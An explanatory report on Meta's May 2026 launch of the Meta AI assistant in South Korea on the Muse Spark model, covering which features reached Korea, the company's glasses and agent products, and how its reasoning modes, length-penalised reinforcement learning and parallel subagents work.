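# The launch of Meta AI in South Korea on the Muse Spark model, May 2026

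## Meta AI and Muse Spark before the Korean launch

On May 13, 2026, Meta, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched its AI assistant, Meta AI, in South Korea through a mobile app and a website. The assistant ran on Muse Spark, a language model Meta had released five weeks earlier.

Meta showed a test version of Meta AI in September 2023. Over the next two years, it brought the assistant to dozens of countries, but not South Korea, mostly by adding it to apps that people already used. Muse Spark's history begins in 2025, when a disappointing model led Meta to reorganise its AI research and, for a time, stop giving away its newest models.

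### The assistant and the model inside it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The program computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. These probabilities depend on billions of numbers in the model, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means running it over a very large body of text and gradually adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. Further training turns the model into a program that answers questions. Llama 3, the model behind Meta AI in 2024, came in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, according to Asia Business Daily's *Instagram and Facebook Also Use AI Chatbots*.

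Developers train a reasoning model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The steps are ordinary tokens, and they become part of the text from which the model produces its answer. They help most with hard questions. Generating them takes time and computing power, so companies often let users choose between a quick answer and a slower one. Meta AI offers this choice through its Instant and Thinking modes. Engadget, in *Meta's Muse Spark model brings reasoning capabilities to the Meta AI app* (2026), counted the choice among the "table stakes for a new model in 2026".

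Muse Spark is a multimodal model that accepts video, images and text but produces only text, according to EMARKETER's *Meta debuts Muse Spark to power AI across its apps*.

That limit helps show why the assistant and the model need separate names. *Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) describes an assistant that generates images during a spoken conversation. If Muse Spark writes only text, another component must make the images, presumably an image generator that receives a written request. Web search results also come from outside the model. Asia Business Daily reported that Meta arranged in 2024 for the assistant to use results from Google's and Microsoft's search engines.

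Meta AI is therefore a model plus the instructions, tools and filters that Meta puts around it. Meta has repeatedly replaced the model and kept the name. eSafety's *Meta AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, describes the service as built on Llama 3, which was right in 2024 but is now two generations out of date. A test score from sending questions straight to Muse Spark is evidence about the model, but what a user in Seoul sees also depends on the instructions, tools and filters.

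### From a test version to a separate app

After its September 2023 preview, Meta AI was available only in the United States until April 18, 2024. That day, Meta released Llama 3 and made a new, free version of the assistant available in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger and on a website, meta.ai. In *Meet Your New Assistant* (2024), Meta said it believed this was the most intelligent assistant people could use for free.

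Accounts differ on how many countries got it. Asia Business Daily reported about ten, including the United States, while PYMNTS, working from Meta's press release, reported more than a dozen besides the United States. The higher figure is probably right, since *Meta AI chatbot is coming to the Philippines*, an article from later that year, lists 13 countries, including Australia and Zimbabwe, without counting the United States. All of them received an English version. Asia Business Daily noted at the time that Meta had given no date for Korea.

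Meta (2024) reported that the assistant was available in 22 countries by July 23, when it added several Latin American countries and languages including French, German, Hindi and Spanish. It also added a much larger optional model, Llama 405B, for hard mathematics and coding questions. In October it announced 21 more places, for a total of 43. The Philippines and the United Kingdom were to get the assistant immediately, and Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam were among those that would get it later. Neither Korea nor the Korean language appears in these plans.

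Before Meta AI had its own mobile app, people mostly used it inside other apps, through an icon in a chat or a search bar. The separate app came out on Tuesday, April 29, 2025 (Axios, *New Meta app aims to make AI a social experience*, 2025). Meta (2025) built it with Llama 4, designed it around spoken conversation and added a feed called Discover, where users could share their prompts. The app also replaced the one that owners of Meta's camera-equipped glasses had used to manage their devices. In the same announcement, Meta said that people around the world were already using the assistant every day in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger.

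Joo (2026), in *Finally landing in Korea"... Meta AI joins the AI chatbot battle*, wrote that the service had reached Korea about a year after its global launch "in April last year", and Jo (2026), in *Now It's Time to Monetize AI*, counted the same way. Both counted from the launch of the separate app. The wait was about 25 months from the release on Llama 3 and two years and eight months from the first test version.

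### The billion users

Meta's user figures from the same period should be read with similar care. The company reported almost 500 million monthly users in October 2024. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then said 2025 would be the year an AI assistant reached more than a billion people. Campus Technology's *Meta Launches Stand-Alone AI App* (2025) reported that ambition alongside an internal count of 700 million monthly users. At the shareholder meeting in May 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta AI had reached a billion monthly users across the company's apps. On May 12, 2026, the day before the Korean launch, Meta wrote that the upgraded assistant and its model were "reaching billions of people across our apps".

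These totals include people who use the assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger, whether or not they have installed the Meta AI app. Someone who taps the icon once in a group chat counts as a user for that month. "Reaching" is also looser than "using", and the May 2026 statement includes neither a number nor a period. The billion figure could still be true, but it is a poor guide to Korea, where Meta launched only the app and the website, without the access through its other apps that had supplied most of its users elsewhere.

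### Why Meta started again

Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025, in two versions called Scout and Maverick (Jaiswal, 2025, *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*, Reuters). Engadget later wrote of an "icy reception". *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026) described the reaction to the Llama family more mildly as "middling", both among users and in independent rankings. These are journalists' summaries, not measurements, but both describe a weak reception, and Meta's spending suggests that its management had reached a similar view.

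Within a few months Zuckerberg had created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), and put Alexandr Wang in charge as chief AI officer. Wang had founded Scale AI, which prepares training data for other companies' models, and joined Meta as part of a deal in which Meta invested in Scale AI. Miller (2026), in *Meta's Muse Spark Faces API Delays and Developer Challenges*, puts the investment at $14.3 billion. The cost of the laboratory is additional. Bloomberg, in *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), described a "multibillion-dollar overhaul" and a team of "expensive AI researchers". The division is named after Meta's stated goal of "personal superintelligence", roughly a very capable assistant for each person.

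Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called the first model to follow this spending a bellwether for Zuckerberg's AI push. Meta said it had rebuilt its AI systems from the ground up in nine months, which puts the start of the work at about July 2025. According to *Life After Llama*, an analysis of the release, the rebuilding included the model's design, the choice of training data and the methods used in the first and longest stage of training.

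The same analysis reports Meta's main evidence that the rebuilding paid off, a claim that Muse Spark matches Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because Meta has not disclosed the model's parameter count, architecture or training data. Meta called this first model "small and fast by design" and said that larger ones were in development.

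### From open weights to a closed model

Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, and began using it in the Meta AI app and website that day. Unlike the Llama models, Muse Spark was a closed model.

When a company releases an open-weight model, it publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further. Meta usually called Llama "open source", a term that in its stricter sense requires more than the weights. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and everyone else has to use the model through the company's products or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Others can't run a closed model themselves because they don't have the weights, though Bloomberg explained "closed" as meaning that Meta would not publish the design and code.

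Upstage, a Korean startup, built its own AI model by fine-tuning Meta's Llama, or training it further on material of its choosing. Meta advertises the case in *See how emerging technologies are transforming the way people live*. A Korean company could therefore build on Meta's models before Korean users had official access to its assistant. From May 2026, anyone in Korea could use Muse Spark through Meta AI, but no company there could download it. When Meta released the model, it offered API access only to "select partners" in a private preview, and Miller reported on June 4 that developers still had no public API.

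Closed weights also limit what outsiders can learn about a model. Researchers who have a copy can repeat a test on the same version or examine its internals. With Muse Spark, they depend on the access Meta grants, and Meta can change the model behind the app at any time.

Meta never presented the change as permanent. In April it said that it hoped to open-source later versions, and Zuckerberg promised on Threads that the Muse family would include open models. One of these, Muse Spark Open, followed in October 2026, five months after the Korean launch. In *메타, 매개변수 8천160억개 규모 개방형 AI 모델 공개*, 정 (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24 that it has 816 billion parameters and weights that anyone can download. It was a separate release and did not open the model Meta AI had launched with in Korea.

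### Whether Koreans could use Meta AI earlier

People in South Korea apparently had no official access to Meta AI before May 2026. Korea was missing from Meta's country lists in 2024, and both Korean reports from May 2026 describe the assistant as arriving that month. The glasses did not offer official access any earlier, since Meta (2026) set their Korean launch for May 25, twelve days after the app's.

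Some Koreans very likely used Meta AI before the launch through a VPN, software that makes a connection appear to come from another country. *Meta AI is now officially live in Taiwan* (Rocky, 2025) reports that people in Taiwan had to do this before Meta AI reached Taiwan and Japan in November 2025. Even on the day of the announcement, Rocky's Facebook account still showed a notice that the assistant was not yet available in the region, because Meta was admitting users gradually. No count exists of Koreans who used a VPN for Meta AI, and there is little reason to think there were many, since ChatGPT and other rivals were openly available in Korea.

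Meta has given no public reason for the delay. In its April 2026 announcement, the company promised the new features to "more countries" in the coming weeks without naming Korea, and neither Joo nor Jo explains the delay. By contrast, when Meta suspended its plans for Europe in 2024, it said that the Irish data protection authority had objected and that without European data it could offer only "a second-rate experience", in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Meta is 'disappointed' that Meta AI can't launch in Europe*.

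A 2025 privacy review of a planned Meta service in South Korea is not evidence that a regulator held up Meta AI there too. Lee (2025), in *Microsoft, Meta seek South Korea's pre-launch privacy review for AI services*, reported on May 13, 2025, exactly a year before the launch, that the Personal Information Protection Commission was reviewing the service. The Meta service that the commission approved two weeks later was a face-recognition tool for catching advertisements that impersonate celebrities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission approved Meta's celebrity impersonation blocking service* (2025). The commission cited the same tool when it looked back on its reviews that September, as MLex reported in *South Korea's PIPC says companies credit pre-launch reviews with cutting legal uncertainty* (2025).

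Meta may also have waited until the assistant's Korean was good enough. It told Joo that it was working to reflect Korean culture, language and context in the assistant, but that work was still in progress at the launch, and Meta did not connect it with the delay.

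## What Meta released in Korea, and when

In an article published online at 6 a.m. on May 14, 2026, Joo of Financial News, a Korean business daily, described the Korean Meta AI app and website as already open. Joo did not give the launch day, but the timing fits May 13. Meta had published a large update to the assistant on May 12 at 7 a.m. Pacific time (11 p.m. in Seoul), so a May 13 launch would have come within about a day of it. Most of what was in that update has not been confirmed for Korea.

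### The app and the website

According to Joo, Korean users could ask the assistant questions and have it analyse images, search for information, generate content and create "simple web-based output". They could switch between Instant mode and Thinking mode, which Joo called "Reasoning mode". The assistant could also run several agents at once on a single request.

This list comes from the newspaper, where Joo cited "the IT industry" for the arrival of the app and website but gave no source for the individual features. Meta's own posts of April 8 and May 12 describe most of the same abilities without mentioning Korea. In April, Meta promised both modes wherever the app and website were already available, which did not yet include Korea. Joo's list is believable because it closely matches Meta's general description, but for the same reason it may be based more on Meta's publicity than on anyone's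 use of the Korean app.

Some of the items are vague, such as "content generation", which could mean text, pictures or both. Pictures would depend on whether Meta had switched on an image generator alongside Muse Spark in Korea. Joo's description of the web feature also sounds more modest than Meta's. In its April post, Meta offered custom websites and small games made from a written request, such as a party-planning dashboard, a retro arcade game and a flight simulator.

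Neither Joo nor Meta's two posts confirm that users in Korea can upload documents, such as long reports or spreadsheets, for analysis. Joo mentioned only images, and Meta wrote in April about photos and health questions "involving images and charts". A user could presumably photograph a printed page and ask about it, but that is a different function from uploading a document.

Joo attributed one statement about the Korean service directly to Meta, which said its work on Korean culture, language and context was meant to make AI "more relevant and natural in the daily lives of Korean users". Joo mentioned no concrete measures, such as Korean training data, a local partner or a test of the assistant's Korean, and no date for finishing the work, so the statement is best read as an intention.

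### Florida and the airport snacks

Joo illustrated the service with a family trip to Florida and a stand of airport snacks. Both examples come from Meta's April 8 post, which announced the features for the United States.

In Meta's version of the Florida trip, one agent drafts the itinerary, another compares Orlando with the Keys and a third looks for activities suitable for children. Joo left out the comparison. In Meta's snack example, the assistant uses a photo of an airport shelf to identify and rank the snacks with the most protein. In Joo's version, the user opens the app and points the camera at the stand.

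That last change may just be loose paraphrase, but it could mislead. Meta described a separate feature, which it brought to the app on May 12, as pointing a camera at something and asking about it in real time. Joo's example clearly derives from the older one about a photo, so it is weak evidence that the live feature had reached Korea.

Neither example shows how the assistant performed in Korea. Ranking snacks there would require reading Korean labels, and planning a family holiday would often require finding Korean hotels and timetables. The April post does not cover either task.

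### The global update of May 12

The May 12 update made three main additions to the app. The first was more natural spoken conversation. Meta wrote that users could interrupt the assistant, change the subject or switch languages, and that it could bring up maps and Reels, Instagram's short videos, while they talked. The second was "live AI", the real-time camera feature already on Meta's glasses. Users could point the phone at a landmark, or at something that needed fixing at home, and ask about it.

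The third addition was to shopping. The assistant could now search nearby listings on Facebook Marketplace, where people sell new and used goods, alongside products from elsewhere online. It put the results on a map, and users could narrow them by price, style or distance. Users could also name a brand or creator to browse their public posts.

It is unconfirmed whether Koreans received any of these three additions. Joo mentioned none of them, and Meta did not say which countries would get them. Meta may have released them to everyone with the app at once, so that Koreans had them from the first day, or it may have started in the United States, as it did with its new features in April. Spoken conversation seems the most likely to have reached Korea early, because it needs little that is specific to a country apart from decent spoken Korean. Marketplace search is more doubtful, since it is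 useful only where there are enough listings nearby.

Meta said Muse Spark would reach Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses in the United States and Canada over the next few weeks, and a glasses model with a built-in display in the summer. The company was also starting to use Muse Spark for the assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads, though Koreans did not yet have the assistant in those apps. It was testing private side chats, in which one member of a group could ask the assistant about the group's discussion without the others seeing.

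### Instagram, Facebook and Messenger

Joo wrote that Meta was "expected" to extend the Korean service to Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and the company's glasses, but gave no dates. Joo did not list WhatsApp, which Meta named in its own plans.

The glasses followed within two weeks. In early December 2026, the apps still had no confirmed Korean release date. Meta may have added the assistant to one or more of them without much publicity, since it often gives users access gradually. In April, Meta promised to bring the new features to these apps and to more countries, but it did not say which apps would get them in which country.

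### The glasses

On May 19, Meta announced the Korean release of its camera-equipped glasses, according to Asia Business Daily's *Meta AI Glasses Arrive in Korea* (2026), and they went on sale on May 25. *A smart look*, a photo report in Korea JoongAng Daily, shows a shopper trying on a pair that day at the Shinsegae department store in central Seoul.

The glasses came in two lines, both made with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica and each starting at 690,000 won. The second-generation Ray-Ban Meta came in Wayfarer, Skyler and Headliner styles, and Oakley Meta came in the sports-oriented Vanguard and the more casual HSTN. Department stores, duty-free shops and opticians sold both lines. The glasses have a camera, speakers and a microphone, and the wearer starts the assistant by saying "Hey Meta". DigitalToday, a Korean technology outlet, called the price a considerable barrier because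 the glasses have no display in the lens.

Meta evidently reused the summary from its post for Japan in its announcement of the Korean launch. The summary, which is the same in both posts, states that Ray-Ban Meta "is now available in Japan", where Meta (2026) started sales on May 21. It also lists two styles called Blayzer Optics and Scriber Optics. In the body of the Korean announcement, Meta wrote that two types for people with prescription lenses would come later. These are probably the same two styles, so the summary is not good evidence that Koreans could buy them in May.

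It is also unclear which model ran the assistant on these glasses. Meta advertised them in Korea with "integrated Meta AI" and did not mention Muse Spark. Less than two weeks earlier, it had limited the first release of Muse Spark on glasses to the United States and Canada. Korean buyers may therefore have had Muse Spark in the phone app and an older model on their glasses, both under the name Meta AI. It has not been established whether or when Muse Spark reached the glasses in Korea.

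*3초면 답변 뚝딱"…韓 상륙 메타 ‘AI 글래스’ 써보니* (박, 2026) describes a ZDNet Korea reporter's trial of the glasses at Meta's Seoul office on June 4. When the reporter asked in Korean about the glycaemic index of a *chamoe*, a yellow Korean melon, the assistant named the fruit correctly and answered in Korean that its index was moderate. It estimated a breakfast of croissant, egg and milk at 430 to 650 kilocalories, though it told some other visitors 550. It also recognised a Korean novel, *A Thousand Blues*, and summarised the plot. When asked about an outfit, it described white shoes as black, then corrected itself when the reporter objected. Meta had set up the situations, so this was a demonstration, not an independent test, but it shows that the glasses could hold a basic exchange in Korean by early June.

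박 also tried a beta version of live translation. A visitor spoke English, and about two seconds later the words and a Korean translation appeared on the connected phone. Replies in Korean came out in English.

Later reports make the date of Korean support less certain. On July 22, Korea's three large mobile carriers, SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus, all began selling Ray-Ban Meta. *Three Major Telecom Companies Simultaneously Launch 'Ray-Ban Meta'* (Yun, 2026) includes the heading "Meta AI Adds Korean Language Support" but does not explain it, and Stripes Korea wrote that the glasses "now support Korean-language voice commands". Yet 박 had spoken Korean to the glasses seven weeks earlier. Perhaps Meta showed the feature to reporters early and officially switched it on for all owners between the two dates. The journalists may equally have presented an existing feature as new because the carriers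 were promoting it.

The carriers charged the same list prices as other shops, 690,000 won or 740,000 won depending on the model and lenses, but their instalment plans could make the glasses much cheaper. Yun reported that LG Uplus customers on expensive phone plans could get the basic version for about 3,857 won a month over 36 months, about 139,000 won in total. KT let people try the assistant and real-time translation at 11 shops. SK Telecom was considering how to combine the glasses with its own AI service, called A., so the glasses might eventually offer a Korean competitor alongside Meta AI.

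Meta also sells a cheaper range called Meta Glasses, starting at $299. Their live translation supports 20 languages, including Korean, but Korea is not among the 17 countries where Meta lists them for sale.

### Subscriptions and a newer model

The app that Koreans got in May was free. Two weeks later, Meta introduced paid plans, which Financial News' *Meta Launches $7.99-a-Month AI Subscription Plan, Half the Price of Rivals* (2026) reported on May 29. The cheaper plan, called "Meta AI" like the app, cost $7.99 a month and was for people who often generated images and video or used deeper reasoning. "Meta AI Premium", at $19.99, offered stronger reasoning and more image and video generation. Meta would keep a free version.

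Sales of the two plans were to begin in June in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia. The newspaper converted the prices to about 12,000 and 29,900 won for its readers, but Meta had not set these prices for Korea. Korea was not among the first countries to get either plan, and a later Korean release is unconfirmed.

*메타, 코딩AI '뮤즈 스파크 1.1' 공개…오픈AI·앤트로픽 추격* (남, 2026) reported on July 10 that Meta was offering a new version of the model, Muse Spark 1.1, through Thinking mode in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai. If Korea was part of that release, people there who chose Thinking mode used the original Muse Spark for only about two months. Test results for the April model would then describe the Korean service at launch better than the service by autumn.

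### The Muse agent

On September 8, Meta released Muse, an app that carries out everyday tasks for its user, such as booking and shopping. It is a separate product from the Muse Spark model and the Meta AI app. 남 (2026), in *쇼핑·예매부터 현장학습 동의서까지…메타, 개인형 AI 비서 '뮤즈' 공개*, reported that it was available through iPhone and Android apps and WhatsApp. Most of its features were free, according to Financial News' *Meta Platforms Unveils ‘Easy-to-Use’ Consumer AI Agent ‘Muse’; Most Features Free* (2026).

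Muse started in the United States and Canada, according to 안 (2026), *메타 '뮤즈'가 한국기업에 시사하는 것*, a column of September 26. By then some Koreans were looking for ways to get access. 차 (2026), in *한국에 출시도 안 했는데 난리” 한달 만에 주가 30% 폭등…‘우회접속’까지 등장*, reported on October 5 that instructions for signing up through a VPN or a remote browser had been spreading on social media since late September. Korean Google searches for "Muse VPN" were near zero until mid-September and peaked on September 28. Google sets the busiest point in the period to 100, so the peak is evidence of a sudden rise in interest but not of how many people searched or gained access.

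Stefano Fratta, a vice president for privacy policy at Meta, told a forum in September that he hoped for a Korean release of Muse soon and would try to raise its priority at headquarters, but he did not announce one. According to 차, people in the industry also expected a release before long. A Korean version would face a practical obstacle, because Naver and Kakao, the country's two dominant internet platforms, had blocked outside AI agents from their services, which include much of the searching, shopping and messaging that a Korean user might want to delegate.

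Meta launched Muse in Japan on October 23. Japan Today's *Meta launches personal AI agent Muse in Japan* called the country Muse's first market outside North America, so Muse had not launched in Korea earlier. Meta said it would soon connect Muse to Mercari, a Japanese marketplace for used goods, and Money Forward ME, a personal finance app. Its May statement about Korean culture included no such specific local plans. A Korean launch of Muse was still unconfirmed in early December.

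*메타, 스마트폰 없이 쓰는 AI 비서 '뮤즈 참' 12월 출시* (김, 2026) reported on November 20, citing Reuters and The Information, that Meta also intended to release a portable device in December for the holiday shopping season. The device would let people use Muse without a phone, but it would be of little use in Korea until Muse is available there.

### Status of each feature in early December 2026

In the table, "available" means that Meta or a journalist says the feature can be used in Korea. "Announced" means that a Korean release has been planned but not confirmed to have happened, even if only the press has reported the plan.

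| Date in 2026 | Product or feature | Status in Korea | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Natural voice conversation, live camera help and Marketplace search in the app | Not confirmed | Meta named no countries |
| May 13 | Meta AI app and website, with Instant and Thinking modes | Available | Joo, May 14 |
| May 13 | Image analysis, search, content generation, simple web pages and parallel agents | Available | Joo, May 14 |
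| May 13 | Document analysis | Not confirmed | Absent from Joo's list |
| May 14 | Meta AI inside Instagram, Facebook and Messenger | Announced, with no date | Joo called it expected |
| May 25 | Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses, from 690,000 won | Available | Meta |
| May 25 | Ray-Ban Meta styles for prescription lenses | Announced for later | Meta |
| May 28 | Subscriptions at $7.99 and $19.99 a month | Not confirmed | Financial News named three other countries |
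| June 4 | Korean conversation and beta live translation on the glasses | Available, at first in a demonstration | 박; Yun for translation in KT shops by July 22 |
| July 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 in Thinking mode | Not confirmed, but likely | 남 reported it for the app and website |
| September 8 | Muse agent | Not available on October 5, and no launch confirmed since | 차 |
| December | Portable device for Muse | Not confirmed | 김 reported the plan |

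## How Instant mode, Thinking mode and parallel agents work

Meta AI in Korea uses Muse Spark in both Instant mode and Thinking mode. The main difference is how much reasoning the model writes before it answers.

Meta described how it trained the model for this in a technical post on April 8, 2026. The post covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and the reasoning the model does when it answers. It is partly an advertisement and leaves out most of the numbers, but the methods it names are common enough to explain with simple examples.

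### One model, two settings

Both modes probably use the same model, since Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) treats "Meta AI Instant" and "Meta AI Thinking" as two deployments of Muse Spark.

The results can still look quite different. On the model's release day, the programmer Willison asked each mode to draw a pelican on a bicycle (*Meta's new model is Muse Spark*, 2026). Instant mode produced a mangled bicycle and a bird with a rectangular beak. Thinking mode drew a recognisable pelican, in a helmet, on a bicycle of the right shape. Some of the difference could be luck, since there was only one drawing from each mode. Thinking mode also put its drawing in a small web page with software libraries it did not need, so the modes may differ in their instructions as well as the length of their reasoning.

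Meta has not disclosed how the switch between Instant and Thinking modes works. The app might add an instruction to the user's question, set a limit on reasoning tokens or send the question to a separately tuned copy of the model.

Meta's API, released later, offers some hints about Instant mode. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) says developers can set "reasoning effort" from minimal to xhigh. Meta's API documentation adds that Muse Spark always reasons and that the system rejects requests for no reasoning. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article about version 1.1, lists "none" as a level, but Meta's documentation is the better authority. If Instant mode works like the lowest API setting, it also reasons a little before answering.

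Muse Glimmer, a smaller model derived from Muse Spark, takes its reasoning level from a line of text in its instructions, according to *meta-models/Muse-Glimmer-30B*, a page from Doubleword, which sells access to AI models. Neither product shows for certain how Meta AI worked in May, because Glimmer is a different model and the API guide describes Muse Spark 1.1. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) confirms that this version replaced the original in Meta AI in July.

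### Pretraining and the claim of tenfold efficiency

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict tokens. Meta says that rebuilding this stage let it match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute.

Meta based this claim on a series of small models. It fitted a curve, known as a scaling law, to show how their performance improved with computation. It then compared how many arithmetic operations the old and new methods needed to reach a given level of performance. To use invented numbers, if Maverick needed 100 units of computation to reach some score and the new methods needed 8, the new methods would be 12.5 times as efficient at that score. The ratio could differ at other scores, because the two curves may have different shapes.

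Outsiders cannot check the claim because Meta's post includes neither the small models' results nor the level of performance Meta chose. They also can't make a good estimate of the training compute themselves. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters active for each token and by the number of training tokens, but Meta published neither number for the April model. The method itself also carries some risk, since a curve that fits small models well may be less accurate for large ones.

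Even if the ratio is right, it covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning or the computation needed to answer users. It may also leave out the computation that went into other companies' models. Quartz (2026) reported that Muse Spark's training data drew on openly available models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google. A Meta spokesperson said the company used distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. It is unclear whether any of this material went into the small models behind the curve.

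Meta has disclosed more about a later version, Muse Spark Open. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters, of which only 42 billion, or about 5%, are active for any one token. gen-ai.news' *Welcome Muse Spark Open* (2026) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only a few specialised parts of the network. This allows the model to be very large and still answer fairly quickly.

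The April model may have had the same kind of design, but this is only a guess. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the open model as version 1.2, two updates after the original.

### Reinforcement learning and sixteen attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, and the training system scores the attempt and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a math problem with a known answer, the score can simply be one for a correct result and zero for a wrong one. Nobody has to write a worked solution, because reasoning that tends to reach the right answer earns a higher score.

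Meta tracked progress with two measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over all the tasks. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, and it can be much higher. For example, if a model solves a task 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that all 16 fail is 0.8<sup>16</sup>, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one success is about 97%.

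Meta reported "log-linear" growth in both measures during training, meaning that each doubling of training steps added roughly the same number of percentage points. It inferred that the model was becoming more reliable without losing the diversity of its reasoning.

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model to a few approaches. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, if the model solves each task 20% of the time, pass@1 is 20% and pass@16 is 97%. If, after training, it solves 60 of the tasks every time and the other 40 never, pass@1 triples to 60%, but pass@16 drops to 60% because more attempts no longer help. If both measures rise, this narrowing has probably not happened on a large scale.

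That is weaker evidence about diversity itself. If the success rate on a hard task rises from 1% to 5%, pass@16 rises from about 15% to 56%, even if every successful attempt uses the same method. Meta also took both measurements on its training tasks, where improvement is least surprising. The more informative result is that accuracy also rose steadily on a separate set of problems the model had not seen in training, though Meta did not identify those problems in the post.

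### Putting a price on long reasoning

Training that scores only the answer tends to favour long reasoning, since extra steps often help and carry no penalty. For a company with as many users as Meta, those steps are expensive. De Paola and colleagues give an API price of $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark 1.1 and confirm in their guide that reasoning tokens count as output. At that price, 6,000 tokens of reasoning cost about 2.6 cents and 1,000 tokens about 0.4 cents. Meta's own costs are presumably lower, but the longer reasoning would still cost several times as much.

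Meta therefore trained Muse Spark to be correct "subject to a penalty on thinking time". In its simplest form, such an objective is:

reward = correctness − λ × tokens used

Here correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ (lambda) sets the penalty for each token. Meta has not published its formula, which may be more complicated.

Suppose, for illustration, that a 1,000-token solution to a problem is right 70% of the time and a 6,000-token solution is right 80% of the time. If λ is the penalty per 1,000 tokens, their average rewards are 0.70 − λ and 0.80 − 6λ. The longer solution gains 0.10 for correctness but loses an extra 5λ for length, so it has the higher average reward only when λ is below 0.02. Its average reward is 0.74 at λ = 0.01 and 0.62 at λ = 0.03, compared with 0.69 and 0.67 for the shorter solution.

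If a question is easy enough that a short solution is right as often as a long one, any length penalty λ above zero favors the short solution. Training with a single value of λ can therefore teach a model to answer simple questions briefly and use more tokens on hard ones, even within the same mode.

### Thought compression

Meta reported an odd pattern on some tests, including problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for secondary school students. As training went on, the model's reasoning first became longer and its results improved. The reasoning then became much shorter, which Meta calls "thought compression", before it lengthened again and the results improved further.

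A constant penalty per token can produce this pattern. The invented figures below all use λ = 0.01 per 1,000 tokens.

| Point in training | Tokens per solution | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 30% | 0.29 |
| After the first lengthening | 5,000 | 80% | 0.75 |
| After compression | 2,000 | 80% | 0.78 |
| After the second lengthening | 4,000 | 88% | 0.84 |

At first, extra tokens improve accuracy enough to easily outweigh the penalty for using them. Once accuracy levels off, the simplest way to raise the reward is to drop repetition and unnecessary checks. After the model learns to reason with fewer tokens, adding more can again improve accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty.

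This reading is plausible, but Meta's post does not establish it. Meta attributed the compression to the penalty but did not say how large the penalty was or whether it stayed constant. If Meta raised it partway through, the shortening would be much less surprising.

*Life After Llama* reports that the finished model used about 59 million tokens to complete a set of tests run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, compared with 116 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 158 million for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because both of those models scored higher and companies divide text into tokens differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the penalty had an effect.

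### Subagents

Longer reasoning costs more money, and it normally makes users wait longer because a model writes its tokens one after another. To add reasoning without the longer wait, Meta has several copies of the model write at the same time.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a task takes 8,000 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second. One agent takes 80 seconds. If four subagents write 2,000 tokens each in parallel, they finish in 20 seconds, and the main agent needs another 5 seconds to write a 500-token summary. The user waits 25 seconds instead of 80. The total rises by about 6%, to 8,500 tokens.

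In practice the saving would usually be smaller. Each subagent has to process its own instructions, and the main agent has to wait for the slowest one and process all four reports. The work also has to split into independent parts, which is possible when comparing four hotels but not in a proof where each step depends on the last.

Willison asked Meta AI for a list of its tools. It described 16, including one that starts an independent subagent and "returns its final text response". If the description is accurate, the main agent receives the subagent's conclusion but none of the reasoning behind it. This gives the main agent less text to process, but also makes it less likely to notice a mistake. A model's description of its own tools is not always reliable. Willison tried several of the other tools and they worked, but did not report testing this one.

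### Contemplating mode

Subagents usually take different parts of a task, but in Contemplating mode, several copies of the model work on the same hard problem. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, the copies generate solutions and repeatedly revise them, and then the system combines the results into one answer. When Meta tested this mode, it scored only that final answer.

The time and computation required therefore differ from those in the subagent example. If eight copies each write 8,000 tokens at the same time, the first round still takes 80 seconds at 100 tokens a second, but it uses 64,000 tokens. Meta claims the mode performs better than a single agent that thinks for longer, with a similar wait, but acknowledges in its June report that the mode needs "substantially more" computation. Meta has not disclosed how many copies it runs.

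If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer about 97% of the time, but an answer picked from them at random will still be right only 20% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether the system can identify the good answer or improve the bad ones.

Meta's safety team tested a parallel system similar to Contemplating mode on some of the team's hardest hacking challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. Repeated independent attempts by Muse Spark had a higher success rate than the parallel system at every budget tested, from $10 to $500 per challenge.

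That is probably because success in such a challenge is easy to verify automatically. One correct attempt is enough, so tokens spent comparing and revising answers are largely wasted. Most questions to an assistant have no automatic check. The result gives reason to doubt that Contemplating mode is the best use of computation for every task, but it does not show that the mode is a poor choice for a difficult physics question.

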